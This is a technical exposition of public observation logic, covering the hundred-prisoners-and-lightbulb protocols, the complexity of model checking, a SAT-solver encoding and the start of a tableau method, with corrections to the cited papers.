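To install a protocol, one gives each world of the product the expression $\pi_\rho$ for the facts $\rho$ that are true there. Installation itself does not change any facts. An observation $w$ then deletes worlds, keeps links and replaces expressions with their residuals as before, but the facts at each surviving world become

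$$V'(s) = r(V(s),w).$$

Facts therefore no longer persist. Instead,

$$\langle a\rangle p \leftrightarrow \langle a\rangle\top \wedge \iota(a,p)$$

holds in every model. The formula $\neg l\wedge\langle t\rangle l$, which basic POL makes unsatisfiable, is now true wherever the light is off and someone can press the switch. Perfect recall and no miracles still hold for single actions, because their proofs depend only on which worlds and links remain. The condition for learning a fact from an action becomes

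$$\langle a\rangle K_i\,p \leftrightarrow \langle a\rangle\top \wedge K_i(\langle a\rangle\top \rightarrow \iota(a,p)).$$

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate the update with a child playing with a seat. Dora is outside the room and doesn't know whether the seat is upright ($p$). The child pulls it down ($a$) if it is upright and up ($b$) if it isn't. The protocol model has two points, ${?p}\cdot a$ and ${?\neg p}\cdot b$, which Dora cannot tell apart. When she comes in and sees $a$, she knows that the seat is not upright now, because $a$ happens only if $p$ is true, and it makes $p$ false. In basic POL she would conclude that the seat is upright.

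Dynamic epistemic logic can simplify actions like pressing a switch. According to *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2008), every event in that logic corresponds to one whose postconditions only make propositions true or false. Pressing the switch can then be split into turning the light on and turning it off. In POL, splitting $t$ into two letters would change what agents learn. Someone outside the room who hears only the click should not find out whether the light is now on, but with two letters she would. An action model avoids this because it can make the two events indistinguishable to her.

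### A hundred prisoners and a light bulb

The main application in the 2014 article is a puzzle about a hundred prisoners and a light. In *Verifying One Hundred Prisoners and a Lightbulb*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Wu could trace the puzzle back only to 2001. The prisoners are about to go into isolation cells. After that, the guard will interrogate them one at a time in a room with a light and a switch. The interrogations have no fixed order or interval, but every prisoner will always get another turn at some point. The light is off at first, and the prisoners know this.

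During an interrogation, a prisoner can press the switch, do nothing, or announce that all the prisoners have been in the room. If the announcement is true, they all go free, but if false, they all die. They can agree on a protocol before they are put in their cells, but after that the switch is their only means of communication.

**Protocol 1.** Prisoner 0 is the leader, and the other $n$ are followers. Each follower turns the light on the first time he finds it off and never presses the switch again. The leader turns the light off whenever he finds it on. After doing so $n$ times, he makes the announcement.

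This works because each follower turns the light on only once. If the leader has turned it off $n$ times, all $n$ followers must have been in the room.

Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Wu calculate in *One Hundred Prisoners and a Lightbulb* that the protocol takes 100 prisoners an average of 10,418 days, about 28.5 years, if the guard picks one at random each day. Waiting for the leader accounts for 9,900 of those days, because he has to turn the light off 99 times and the guard takes an average of 100 days to pick him each time.

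Prisoners who can count the days could shorten the wait by more than three years by making the first person to enter the room twice their leader. His second visit happens around day 13, when he can infer that 11 others have already been there. Majerech (2022), in *100 prisoners and a lightbulb*, reports strategies based on the number of visits so far that take fewer than 3,390 visits on average. Prisoners can't use these strategies in the 2014 article's puzzle because the intervals between visits are unknown.

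**Protocol 2.** Everyone acts as in Protocol 1, but the followers also keep a count. A follower adds one to his count if he finds the light on and it was off when he last left the room. On his first visit, he adds one if the light is on, since it was off at the start. He also adds one when he is about to turn it on himself. A follower whose count reaches $n$ makes the announcement.

### The protocols as expressions

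Each prisoner $i$ has four actions: he enters ($e_i$), presses the switch ($t_i$), makes the announcement ($a_i$) and leaves ($x_i$). The facts are as follows:

| Proposition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $l$ | the light is on |
| $\textit{fin}$ | someone has made the announcement |
| $q_i$ | prisoner $i$ has pressed the switch |
| $m_i$ | the light was on when follower $i$ last left |
| $p_i^j$ | prisoner $i$ has counted to at least $j$ |

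This makes $(n+2)^2$ propositions, or 16 for three prisoners and 10,201 for a hundred. The actions change them in these ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\iota(a_i,\textit{fin}) &= \top \\
\iota(x_i,m_i) &= l \\
\iota(t_i,q_i) &= \top \\
\iota(t_i,l) &= \neg l \\
\iota(t_0,p_0^j) &= p_0^j \vee (p_0^{j-1}\wedge l) \\
\iota(e_i,p_i^j) &= p_i^j \vee \big(p_i^{j-1}\wedge((\neg m_i\wedge l)\vee(\neg q_i\wedge\neg l))\big)
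\end{aligned}
$$

The last two lines, for $j > 0$, describe how the leader and the followers count. Every right-hand side uses the values from before the action, so a single press raises the leader's count by only one. If only $p_0^0$ is true, pressing the switch makes $p_0^1$ true, but $p_0^2$ stays false because it depends on the old value of $p_0^1$.

Protocol 1 is the expression

$$\eta_1 = \Big({?\neg\textit{fin}}\cdot\sum_{i=0}^{n} e_i\cdot\theta_i\cdot x_i\Big)^*,$$

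where $\theta_i$ describes what prisoner $i$ does in the room:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\theta_0 &= {?l}\cdot t_0\cdot({?p_0^n}\cdot a_0 + {?\neg p_0^n}) + {?\neg l} \\
\theta_i &= {?(\neg l\wedge\neg q_i)}\cdot t_i + {?\neg(\neg l\wedge\neg q_i)} \quad\text{for } i>0.
\end{aligned}
$$

For Protocol 2, $\eta_2$ has the same form and the same $\theta_0$, but each follower's part becomes

$$\theta'_i = {?p_i^n}\cdot a_i + {?\neg p_i^n}\cdot\theta_i.$$

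The basic method would fail here because the test $?p_0^n$ checks a fact that the press just before it may have changed. At the start, the light is off, nobody has pressed the switch and all counts are zero. The function $f_\rho$ would therefore reduce $\theta_0$ to $\varepsilon$ and every other $\theta_i$ to $t_i$. An observer would then expect the leader never to press the switch, the followers to press it on every visit, and nobody to make an announcement.

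The initial model $M$ has a single world $s$ where anything may happen and only the propositions $p_i^0$ are true. The normal form therefore needs only one of the expressions $\pi_\rho$.

### Two runs with three prisoners

With three prisoners, $n$ is 2. Suppose that they follow Protocol 1 and the guard calls them in the order 1, 0, 2, 0.

| Prisoner | Actions | Light | Leader's count |
|---|---|---|---|
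| (start) | | off | 0 |
| 1 | $e_1\,t_1\,x_1$ | on | 0 |
| 0 | $e_0\,t_0\,x_0$ | off | 1 |
| 2 | $e_2\,t_2\,x_2$ | on | 1 |
| 0 | $e_0\,t_0\,a_0$ | off | 2 |

The leader can't make the announcement the first time he turns the light off, but he can the second time:

$$M,s \models [!\eta_1]\langle e_1t_1x_1e_0t_0\rangle\big(\neg\langle a_0\rangle\top \wedge \langle x_0e_2t_2x_2e_0t_0\rangle\langle a_0\rangle\top\big).$$

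Now suppose that they follow Protocol 2 and the order is 1, 2, 0, 2.

| Prisoner | Actions | Light | Leader's count | Count of 1 | Count of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $e_1\,t_1\,x_1$ | on | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | $e_2\,x_2$ | on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | $e_0\,t_0\,x_0$ | off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $e_2\,a_2$ | off | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On his first visit, follower 2 finds the light on and infers that follower 1 has been there. On his second visit it is off, so the leader must have been there too. He is about to turn it on himself, which brings his count to 2. He makes the announcement without pressing the switch, while the leader's count is still 1.

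For three prisoners called at random, the chance that a follower announces before the leader is $5/8$, not the 50% given by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Wu. Suppose follower 1 is the first to turn the light on. With probability $1/2$, follower 2 comes in before the leader and is then certain to announce first, as in the table. Otherwise the leader comes in before follower 2 and turns the light off. Follower 1 can still announce first if he returns before follower 2 turns the light on, and returns again after that but before the leader does. This has probability $1/4$, so the total is $1/2 + 1/2\cdot 1/4 = 5/8$.

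The published figure is too low mainly because, in the situation from the table, the calculation requires follower 2 to make his second visit before follower 1 returns, even though a visit by follower 1 at that point changes nothing. For 100 prisoners, the three authors give an upper bound of $5.63\times 10^{-72}$, so followers gain practically nothing by counting.

### Checking that announcements are true

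To show that the protocols are safe, van Ditmarsch and colleagues check that whenever someone can make the announcement, everyone else has pressed the switch:

$$
\begin{aligned}
M,s &\models [!\eta_1][\Sigma^*]\Big(\langle a_0\rangle\top \rightarrow \bigwedge_{j\neq 0}q_j\Big), \\
M,s &\models [!\eta_2][\Sigma^*]\bigwedge_{i\geq 0}\Big(\langle a_i\rangle\top \rightarrow \bigwedge_{j\neq i}q_j\Big).
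\end{aligned}
$$

(The article has $q_i$ instead of $q_j$ in the formula for Protocol 1.) Anyone who has pressed the switch has been in the room, and the person making the announcement is there at the time, so the announcement is true.

The operator $[\Sigma^*]$ covers any number of interrogations, in any order. The dynamic epistemic logic in *Verifying One Hundred Prisoners and a Lightbulb* lacks unlimited repetition, so van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Wu had to prove the correctness of Protocol 1 outside the logic.

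In Protocol 2, each step in a follower's count corresponds to a different follower turning the light on, including the turn he is about to take. A count of $n$ therefore accounts for all the followers. If $n$ is at least 2, it also accounts for the leader, because he must turn the light off before it can go on a second time.

If there were only one follower, he would find the light off on his first visit, count the press he was about to make, and reach $n = 1$. He would make the announcement immediately, even if the leader had never been in the room. The article therefore assumes at least two followers.

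Both protocols also depend on the light being off at the start. If it were on and the prisoners entered in the order 0, 1, 0, the leader in Protocol 1 would count to 2 and make the announcement even though follower 2 had not been in the room. For prisoners who don't know the initial state, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Wu propose that each follower turn the light on twice and that the leader count to $2n$. At most one step in his count can be due to the initial state, so when he reaches $2n$, every follower must have turned the light on at least once.

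The correctness formulas say only that no announcement is false. One can also use POL to express that an announcement always remains possible,

$$[\Sigma^*](\neg\textit{fin} \rightarrow \langle\Sigma^*\rangle\textit{fin}),$$

and this is true after installing either protocol. But POL can't express the assumption that the guard keeps calling everyone, because that concerns infinite sequences and observations are finite. Linear temporal logic can express it.

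### What the guard can predict

The guard $g$ is the only agent in this model. He sees every action, as POL requires of all agents. The prisoners don't see one another's visits, so the model represents what they remember as facts, such as $m_i$ and $p_i^j$, instead of representing their knowledge with $K_i$.

To say that the guard knows whether prisoner $i$ can make the announcement next, let

$$\chi_i = (\langle a_i\rangle\top \rightarrow K_g\langle a_i\rangle\top) \wedge (\neg\langle a_i\rangle\top \rightarrow K_g\neg\langle a_i\rangle\top).$$

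If the protocol is public, the model has only one world at every stage, so every $\chi_i$ is always true. The guard can then predict every announcement, because under these protocols a prisoner who can make an announcement has no other option.

The prisoners could make this harder by telling the guard that they are using one of the two protocols but not which one. The protocol model $A$ then has a point $u$ with $\eta_1$ and a point $v$ with $\eta_2$, and the guard can't tell them apart. After installation there are two worlds, $(s,u)$ and $(s,v)$.

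These worlds start with the same facts, and every action has the same effect in both, so their facts stay the same as long as both survive. The guard therefore always knows all the facts, including what each follower would have counted. But he doesn't always know what a follower will do. After the order 1, 2, 0, when follower 2 has just come in again, the guard knows that $p_2^2$ is true. The follower must now make the announcement under Protocol 2, but turn on the light under Protocol 1. The guard considers both possible, so $\chi_2$ is false.

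The follower's next action settles the question. If he makes the announcement, this deletes $(s,u)$. If he presses the switch, this deletes $(s,v)$, and from then on the guard knows that the prisoners are using Protocol 1 and can predict every announcement. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues express the general principle, for Protocol 1 as the actual protocol, by

$$\bigwedge_{0<j\leq n}[!A_u][\Sigma^*\cdot e_j]\Big(p_j^n \rightarrow [(t_j+x_j)\cdot\Sigma^*]\bigwedge_{0\leq i\leq n}\chi_i\Big).$$

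The formula includes $x_j$ because a follower who has reached $n$ may also have no reason to press the switch under Protocol 1, in which case he leaves. Either way, the guard can infer which protocol is in use because the follower does not make the announcement.

The guard gets this chance only if some follower reaches $n$, because the two protocols allow the same actions until then. With a hundred prisoners called at random, the leader will almost certainly make the announcement first, and the guard will never learn which protocol they used.

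## Checking a formula in a given model

Checking whether $\langle\pi\rangle\varphi$ is true at a world means looking for a word in $L(\pi)$ that can occur there and makes $\varphi$ true. If $\pi$ contains a star, there may be infinitely many words, and a program that tries them one by one will never stop if none of them works. Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) solve this problem by showing that the words lead to only finitely many updated models.

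### Six models for every sequence of lights

An update leaves the facts and links of the surviving worlds alone. Two updated models can therefore differ only in what agents still expect at each world. If a computer stores each expression as a finite automaton, all it has to record after an observation is which states each automaton could now be in. An automaton with $n_t$ states has $2^{n_t}$ sets of states, so a model $M$ has at most

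$$\prod_{t\in S} 2^{n_t}$$

different updated models $M|_w$, however many words $w$ there are.

The actual number is often far smaller. In the traffic-light model, the driver expects $F = (g^*ar^*)^*$ in France and $E = (g^*ar^*a)^*$ elsewhere. The sequences of lights that can occur there lead to just six models:

| Model | Expected in France | Expected elsewhere | After $g$ | After $a$ | After $r$ |
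|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $F$ | $E$ | 2 | 3 | none |
| 2 | $g^*ar^*F$ | $g^*ar^*aE$ | 2 | 3 | none |
| 3 | $r^*F$ | $r^*aE$ | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | $r^*F$ | $E$ | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | $g^*ar^*F$ | (deleted) | 5 | 6 | none |
| 6 | $r^*F$ | (deleted) | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Model 1 is the original. "None" means the light deletes every remaining world. Ghosh and colleagues describe this kind of table as a deterministic transition structure whose nodes are epistemic models.

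One can answer questions about infinitely many sequences by reading the table. For example, $[\Sigma^*]\neg K_T\neg f$ is true because the French world, where $f$ holds, is in all six models.

If $\pi$ is more restrictive than $\Sigma^*$, the computer also has to run an automaton for $\pi$. For example, in model 5 the driver knows that she is in France, and $gag$ leads there, but this doesn't make $\langle g^*\rangle K_T f$ true because green lights alone lead only to models 1 and 2.

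### Searching without storing the word

For larger models, even writing down the table can take too much memory. Suppose an agent can't distinguish four worlds with the expressions

$$(a^2)^*b, \quad (a^3)^*b, \quad (a^5)^*b, \quad (a^7)^*b,$$

and that the propositions $p_1$ to $p_4$ are each true at one of them. The formula

$$\langle a\cdot a^*\cdot b\rangle(\hat{K}p_1\wedge\hat{K}p_2\wedge\hat{K}p_3\wedge\hat{K}p_4)$$

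means that after some positive number of $a$'s, $b$ can occur without deleting any of the four worlds. That number must be divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the shortest suitable word has 210 $a$'s and a $b$, although the four expressions contain only 21 letters between them. With the first ten prime numbers, the expressions contain 139 letters and the shortest word has more than six billion.

The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues avoids storing either the table or the word. Its main component is a search that takes a model $M$, a candidate $M'$ and an expression $\pi$, and decides whether some word in $L(\pi)$ turns $M$ into $M'$:

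1. Start the automata for $\pi$ and for all the worlds, and set a counter to zero.
2. If the automaton for $\pi$ accepts the word read so far and the current model is $M'$, answer yes.
3. Otherwise guess a letter, let every automaton read it, and add one to the counter.
4. Go back to step 2, unless the counter has reached its limit. In that case, answer no.

If the automaton for $\pi$ has $m$ states, a word-length limit of $2^m\cdot\prod_{t} 2^{n_t}$ is enough. Any longer word would return the automata to a combination of states they had already been in, so one could cut out the letters in between.

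The search discards each letter as soon as the automata have read it. It needs one bit for each state of each automaton, to record whether the automaton could be in that state, and about the same number of bits for the counter. A counter that goes up to $2^k$ takes about $k$ bits, so the search uses polynomial memory even though the word may be exponentially long.

Real computers can't guess, but Walter Savitch showed in 1970 that an ordinary algorithm can replace any guessing procedure that uses polynomial memory, without needing more than polynomial memory itself. To find out whether one configuration can lead to another within $2^k$ steps, the algorithm tries every possible halfway configuration. For each one, it checks the first half of the route and then reuses the same memory to check the second half. It divides each half in the same way, down to single steps. There are $k$ levels of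 division, and each requires storing only a few configurations. This can take a long time, because the algorithm may repeat the same work very often.

The full algorithm evaluates the formula recursively. For $\hat{K}_i\psi$, it checks $\psi$ at the worlds that agent $i$ can't distinguish from the current one. For $\langle\pi\rangle\psi$, it runs the search on each candidate model in turn and evaluates $\psi$ in those that the search can reach and in which the current world survives. It stores only one candidate for each observation operator it is currently working on, so its memory use is polynomial in the size of the model and the formula, and model checking for POL is therefore in PSPACE.

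The printed pseudo-code has an error at this point. It returns the truth value of $\psi$ in the first candidate that passes the search, even if that value is "false". In the greeting model, for example, the formula $\langle\Sigma^*\rangle K_O\,p_D$ means that the onlooker could learn that the man is Dutch-related. The empty word leads to the original model, where the onlooker doesn't know this. If the algorithm tried this candidate first, it would return "false", although observing $aba$ makes $K_O\,p_D$ true. The loop should return "true" as soon as one candidate makes $\psi$ true, and "false" only after all candidates have failed. The proof in the paper's appendix is about this corrected version.

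The method also extends to actions that change facts. An updated model must then include the current facts at each world, which takes one more bit per world and proposition, and the number of models is still finite. However, deriving the expressions from a protocol in this setting may produce exponentially long ones.

### The farming drone

The same method answers questions about the farming drone, whose three worlds have these expressions:

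- water: $(\textit{right}+\textit{up})^*\cdot(\textit{down}+\textit{left}+\varepsilon)\cdot(\textit{right}+\textit{up})^*$
- power: $(\textit{left}+\textit{down})^*\cdot(\textit{up}+\textit{right}+\varepsilon)\cdot(\textit{left}+\textit{down})^*$
- patrol: $(\textit{right}^+\cdot\textit{down}^+\cdot\textit{left}^+\cdot\textit{up}^+)^*$

Agent 1 considers all three worlds possible, but agent 2 knows whether the drone is patrolling. The programmers want each agent to turn on a valve once it knows the drone needs water, and to prepare the power supply once it knows the drone needs power.

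Small deterministic automata are enough here. For the water world, two states record whether the drone has made its one permitted wrong move, and the same goes for the power world. The patrol world needs five states, one for the start and one for each possible last direction. Counting "deleted" as a further state for each world, there are $3\cdot 3\cdot 6 = 54$ combinations. The drone's moves can lead to only 18 of these in which any world is left, and the water world survives in 10 of the 18:

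| Worlds left | Number of models | Moves that lead to them, for example | Does agent 1 know "water"? | Does agent 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water, power, patrol | 3 | no moves; right; right, down | no | no |
| water, power | 3 | up; down; up, down | no | no |
| water, patrol | 2 | right, right; right, right, down | no | yes |
| water | 2 | up, up; up, up, down | yes | yes |

These ten models are enough to answer every question about what the two agents could learn while the drone is looking for water. After the drone moves right twice, only agent 2 turns on the valve. More moves to the right won't help agent 1, because the drone could be flying along one side of a very large square.

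The last row gives another counterexample to the paper's claim that agent 1 needs at least three moves to learn about the water. A patrol has to begin with a move to the right, so the first move up rules it out, and the second exceeds the number of wrong moves allowed for a drone looking for power.

If the agents started watching in the middle of a patrol, when the drone may well be moving up, the patrol world would remain in the model after two moves up. But agent 1 would still learn about the water from the earlier counterexample, right followed by up. The paper's claim would be correct if the drone could make two wrong moves instead of one, because the power world would then remain in the model after any two moves, and a third could delete it.

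### Two reasons why the problem is hard

Model checking for POL is not only in PSPACE but PSPACE-complete. Chakraborty and colleagues prove this in two ways, using two restricted versions of the language. In the existential fragment, formulas contain observation operators only in the form $\langle\pi\rangle$ and knowledge operators only in the form $\hat{K}_i$, and "not" stands only directly before propositions. In the star-free fragment, all the operators are available but the expressions in them contain no repetition. (The expressions in the model may still contain it.)

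The existential fragment is hard because the shortest suitable observation may be extremely long, as in the example with the prime numbers. That example is a case of the more general problem of deciding whether several automata accept a common word, which Dexter Kozen proved PSPACE-complete in 1977.

To translate it into POL, Chakraborty and colleagues arrange worlds in a chain $0, 0', 1, 1', \ldots, n$. Agent 1 can't tell $i$ from $i'$, and agent 2 can't tell $i'$ from $i+1$. The worlds $i$ and $i'$ expect the words that the $i$th automaton accepts, the worlds $0$ and $0'$ expect $\Sigma^*$, and a proposition $p$ is true only at $n$. The formula is

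$$\langle\Sigma^*\rangle(\hat{K}_1\hat{K}_2)^{n+1}p.$$

The formula is true at $0$ only if some observation leaves the whole chain intact, since deleting any link would disconnect $0$ from $n$.

As printed, however, the formula is always true, because observing the empty word deletes no worlds. A world survives if the observation is a prefix of an expected word, whereas an automaton has to accept the complete word. The end marker $\#$ also solves this problem. If we append it to every expression in the model and replace $\langle\Sigma^*\rangle$ with $\langle\Sigma^*\cdot\#\rangle$, a world survives only if its automaton accepts everything before the marker.

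The proof also uses automata in the model instead of regular expressions, and converting an automaton can produce an exponentially longer expression. The result still holds because finding a common word is also PSPACE-complete for regular expressions.

**Alternation.** Without repetition, no word in $L(\pi)$ is longer than $\pi$ itself. The star-free fragment is hard for another reason: its formulas can alternate between "some observation" and "every observation". This makes it possible to express quantified Boolean formulas, such as

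$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\big((x\vee y)\wedge(x\vee\neg y)\big),$$

which means that $x$ has a truth value that makes both brackets true whatever the value of $y$. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

In the translation, observing $a$ makes $x$ true and observing $a'$ makes it false. The letters $b$ and $b'$ do the same for $y$. Each bracket gets a world, and the world survives if the chosen values make the bracket true. The world for $x\vee y$, for instance, has the expression

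$$(b+b')^*\cdot a\cdot(b+b')^* \;+\; (a+a')^*\cdot b\cdot(a+a')^*.$$

The only agent can't tell the worlds apart, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are each true at one of them. The quantified formula becomes

$$\langle a+a'\rangle[b+b'](\hat{K}_1p_1\wedge\hat{K}_1p_2).$$

After $a$, both worlds survive whichever letter follows, so the formula is true, as it should be. Exchanging the quantifiers to get $\forall x\,\exists y$ should make the formula false, because when $x$ is false, each value of $y$ makes one of the brackets false.

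This proof also needs a repair. Chakraborty and colleagues evaluate the formula at any of the worlds for the brackets, but the observation operator does not cover observations that delete that world. For example, the false formula $\forall x\, x$ gives a model with a single world, whose expression is $a$, and the translation $[a+a']\hat{K}_1p_1$. Since $a'$ cannot occur at that world, the operator covers only $a$, and the translation is true. One can fix this by adding a starting world that is indistinguishable from the others and that no observation deletes, because its expression is $\Sigma^*$.

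### What different questions cost

Formulas that are both star-free and existential avoid both difficulties. A short word for each observation operator and a world for each $\hat{K}_i$ are enough to show that such a formula is true, and a computer can check them quickly. Model checking for this fragment is therefore in NP. It is NP-complete because the translation above, restricted to existential quantifiers, covers the satisfiability problem of propositional logic (SAT), which is NP-complete. This proof doesn't need the extra starting world, since $\langle\pi\rangle$ already requires the current world to survive.

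The pseudo-code for this fragment stops too early, as does the pseudo-code for the full logic. It evaluates the rest of the formula as soon as the letters guessed so far form a word of $L(\pi)$. For a question about "at most four moves", it would consider only the empty sequence. It should instead guess whether to stop or continue.

Model checking in the word fragment requires no search. For each operator $\langle w\rangle$, the computer performs one update and then evaluates the rest of the formula in the updated model, so model checking is in P. Automata are best for performing the updates, because rewriting an expression after every letter can make it much longer.

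Chakraborty and colleagues match these fragments to tasks in epistemic planning:

| Formulas | Model checking | Use in planning |
|---|---|---|
| Word | in P | to check whether a given plan works |
| Star-free and existential | NP-complete | to find a plan of limited length |
| Existential | PSPACE-complete | to find a plan of any length |
| Star-free | PSPACE-complete | to combine the existence of some plans of limited length with the absence of others |
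| All of POL | PSPACE-complete | to do the same without a limit on length |

The existential fragment allows fewer goals than the table suggests. It can only state that agents consider things possible, so it excludes $K_2$, which the goal "agent 2 knows about the water" requires. The paper's own examples of planning for the drone contain $K_2\textit{water}$, so strictly speaking they lie outside the fragment. This doesn't affect the complexity much. If the goal $\varphi$ contains no observation operators, a computer can evaluate it quickly in any one updated model. Checking $\langle\pi\rangle\varphi$ then takes polynomial memory in general, and finding a suitable word is in NP if $\pi$ is star-free.

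Even PSPACE is low compared with the complexity of planning in DEL. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the general planning problem is undecidable with as few as two agents. It becomes decidable if the events only convey information and their preconditions mention only facts, but the known upper bound on memory is then exponential.

### Comparison with other logics

The following results are for models that list every world explicitly.

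| Logic | Model checking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic logic | in P | one can work out which formulas are true at each world, starting with the shortest |
| PAL | in P | each announcement leads to one smaller model |
| Arbitrary PAL | PSPACE-complete | one has to consider every possible announcement |
| DEL with event models | PSPACE-complete | repeated events can make the model exponentially large |
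| POL | PSPACE-complete | one has to consider every observation in $L(\pi)$ |

Arbitrary PAL adds an operator for "after some truthful announcement" to PAL. There are infinitely many formulas to announce, but the effect of an announcement depends only on which worlds it leaves, and a finite model has only finitely many sets of worlds. The solution is similar to that for POL, except that people can announce any true epistemic formula in arbitrary PAL, while the expressions in the model and the formula restrict what can happen in POL. Satisfiability is undecidable for arbitrary PAL and two related logics, which Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and French (2024) call disappointing for applications such as protocol synthesis, but they note that model checking remains decidable.

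DEL is hard for a different reason, since each event can double the number of worlds. The algorithm in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) avoids building the enlarged model. It keeps a list of the events so far and, at each knowledge operator, goes through the enlarged model's worlds one at a time. This shows that the problem is in PSPACE, and a translation of quantified Boolean formulas shows that it is PSPACE-complete.

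de Haan and van de Pol (2018), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, looked for simpler cases among models with equivalence relations, the kind that POL also uses. With one agent, events that don't change facts, and operators that each specify a single event, the problem is in P. It becomes PSPACE-complete if an operator may leave open which of several events occurs, or if there are two agents. In POL a second agent makes no such difference, since the translation of quantified Boolean formulas uses only one.

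The size of an explicit model can be the main obstacle. The muddy children puzzle has $2^n$ worlds for $n$ children, so a method that takes polynomial time in the number of worlds still takes exponential time in the number of children. Symbolic model checking avoids listing the worlds. For the puzzle, it needs only the propositions $m_1, \ldots, m_n$, a formula for the permitted combinations, and, for each child, the set of propositions whose truth values that child can see, which is all except the child's own.

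*Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that model checking for epistemic logic, PAL and DEL is PSPACE-complete on such symbolic models. Epistemic logic and PAL look harder than before only because the input can be exponentially shorter. Chakraborty and colleagues mention symbolic model checking for POL as future work.

### Using a SAT solver

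NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice because programs called SAT solvers are good at finding truth values that satisfy a large propositional formula. Chakraborty and colleagues use this to check $\langle\pi\rangle\varphi$ at a given world when $\pi$ is star-free and $\varphi$ contains no observation operators. They translate the question into a propositional formula that is satisfiable exactly when $\langle\pi\rangle\varphi$ is true at that world.

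Suppose that the word has $k$ letters. The translation uses propositional variables for three kinds of statement:

- The letter at position $j$ is $a$.
- After $j$ letters, a given automaton is in state $q$.
- A given part of $\varphi$ is true at world $u$ after the update.

The propositional formula then requires that each position has exactly one letter and that every automaton starts in its initial state and follows its transitions. At the end, the automaton for $\pi$ must accept the word, and the given world must survive. Further conditions reproduce the truth definition. For example, $K_i\psi$ is true at $u$ exactly when $\psi$ is true at every surviving world that $i$ can't tell from $u$. (The printed condition has $\psi$ at $u$ itself, which would make agents know everything that is true.)

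One example is checking whether two moves of the drone can let agent 2 know about the water while agent 1 still considers a patrol possible. The word has two positions with four possible letters each, so encoding it takes eight variables. The conditions on knowledge require the water and patrol worlds to survive and the power world to be eliminated. The only solution has "right" at both positions, so the solver's answer also contains the plan.

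The automata must be deterministic, meaning that each letter leads to exactly one state. Otherwise the solver could follow a failing run of an automaton and treat the world as deleted even though another run succeeds. Making an automaton deterministic can increase its size exponentially, but Chakraborty and colleagues expect that minimising the automata will usually keep them small.

A Python implementation of the translation, using the SAT solver Glucose, took about 10 milliseconds in 2022 to check whether agent 1 knows about the water after the drone has moved right three times. This shows that the method works on a small example, but not how it performs on large ones. The model has three worlds, and the question belongs to the word fragment, which doesn't require a search. Implementation of the PSPACE-complete cases was left for later.

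No newer tool specifically for POL seems to have appeared. Work on related logics has continued, especially on SMCDEL, a symbolic model checker for DEL. It stores propositional formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that branch on the truth value of one proposition at a time. These diagrams can become exponentially large, so SMCDEL can need more than polynomial memory, but in benchmarks it is faster than programs that use explicit models. Behnke and colleagues have also improved a PAL checker that describes the agents' links by short programs, and they plan to merge it into SMCDEL.

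SMCDEL could already be useful for the word fragment of POL. Formulas of this fragment translate into PAL using propositions $q_w$, which mean "$w$ can occur". In a given model, one can compute beforehand where each $q_w$ is true. Operators with repetition would still require a search like the one Chakraborty and colleagues describe.

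## Deciding whether a formula can be true in any model

Chakraborty and colleagues proved in 2022 that model checking for POL is PSPACE-complete. Model checking requires a model with every world and expression specified, but often we have only a partial description, such as "Bob thinks that the robot moves left only when it needs power". Many models fit such a description, and we may want to know what is true in all of them.

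A satisfiability program can check whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The conclusion follows exactly when no world of any model makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so one can run the program on the premises together with the negation of the conclusion. If the program returns "unsatisfiable", the conclusion follows.

### What two children can learn from a robot

In their 2023 paper, Chakraborty and colleagues apply this to the robot vacuum cleaner that Alice ($A$) and Bob ($B$) are watching. Only Alice knows about the glitch that can send it left or down on its way to the disposal area. The robot is in fact heading for the power source, down and to the left, and the conclusion to test is

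$$\langle\textit{left}+\textit{down}\rangle(K_B\,\textit{power} \wedge \hat{K}_A\,\textit{debris}).$$

It means that some move left or down would show Bob where the robot is going, while Alice would still think it may be going to the disposal area.

One of the premises describes the robot's possible moves:

$$P_n = \bigwedge_{k=0}^{n}[(\textit{left}+\textit{down})^k](\langle\textit{left}\rangle\top \wedge \langle\textit{down}\rangle\top).$$

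After up to $n$ moves towards the power source, the robot can still make another in either direction. Other premises describe what the children consider possible, such as $\hat{K}_A\langle\textit{left}+\textit{down}\rangle\textit{debris}$ for Alice and $\hat{K}_B\,\textit{debris}\wedge\hat{K}_B\,\textit{power}$ for Bob.

The premises that the paper spells out don't entail the conclusion, because none of them says that Bob rules anything out. Take any model of these premises and add a world where the robot isn't heading for the power source and may move in any direction. If only Bob confuses this world with the actual one, all the premises remain true, but no move can teach him that *power* is true. The missing premise is

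$$K_B(\textit{power} \vee [\textit{left}+\textit{down}]\bot),$$

which says that Bob knows the robot can move left or down only if it is heading for the power source.

Alice considers possible a world where the robot is going to the disposal area and can make one of the two moves. By $P_n$, the robot can actually make that move too. When it does, Alice still considers that world possible, while Bob considers possible only worlds where *power* is true, so the conclusion follows. It would not follow with $[\textit{left}+\textit{down}]$ in place of $\langle\textit{left}+\textit{down}\rangle$, since Alice might think that the glitch can only send the robot down. She would then learn as much as Bob from a move to the left.

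### The tableau method

To decide satisfiability for the star-free fragment, Chakraborty and colleagues use a tableau, a systematic attempt to build a model from what the formula requires. The tableau contains three kinds of term:

- $(\sigma\ w\ \psi)$ means that world $\sigma$ survives the observation $w$ and that $\psi$ is true there afterwards.
- $(\sigma\ w\ \checkmark)$ just means that $\sigma$ survives $w$.
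- $(\sigma,\sigma')_i$ means that agent $i$ cannot tell $\sigma$ from $\sigma'$.

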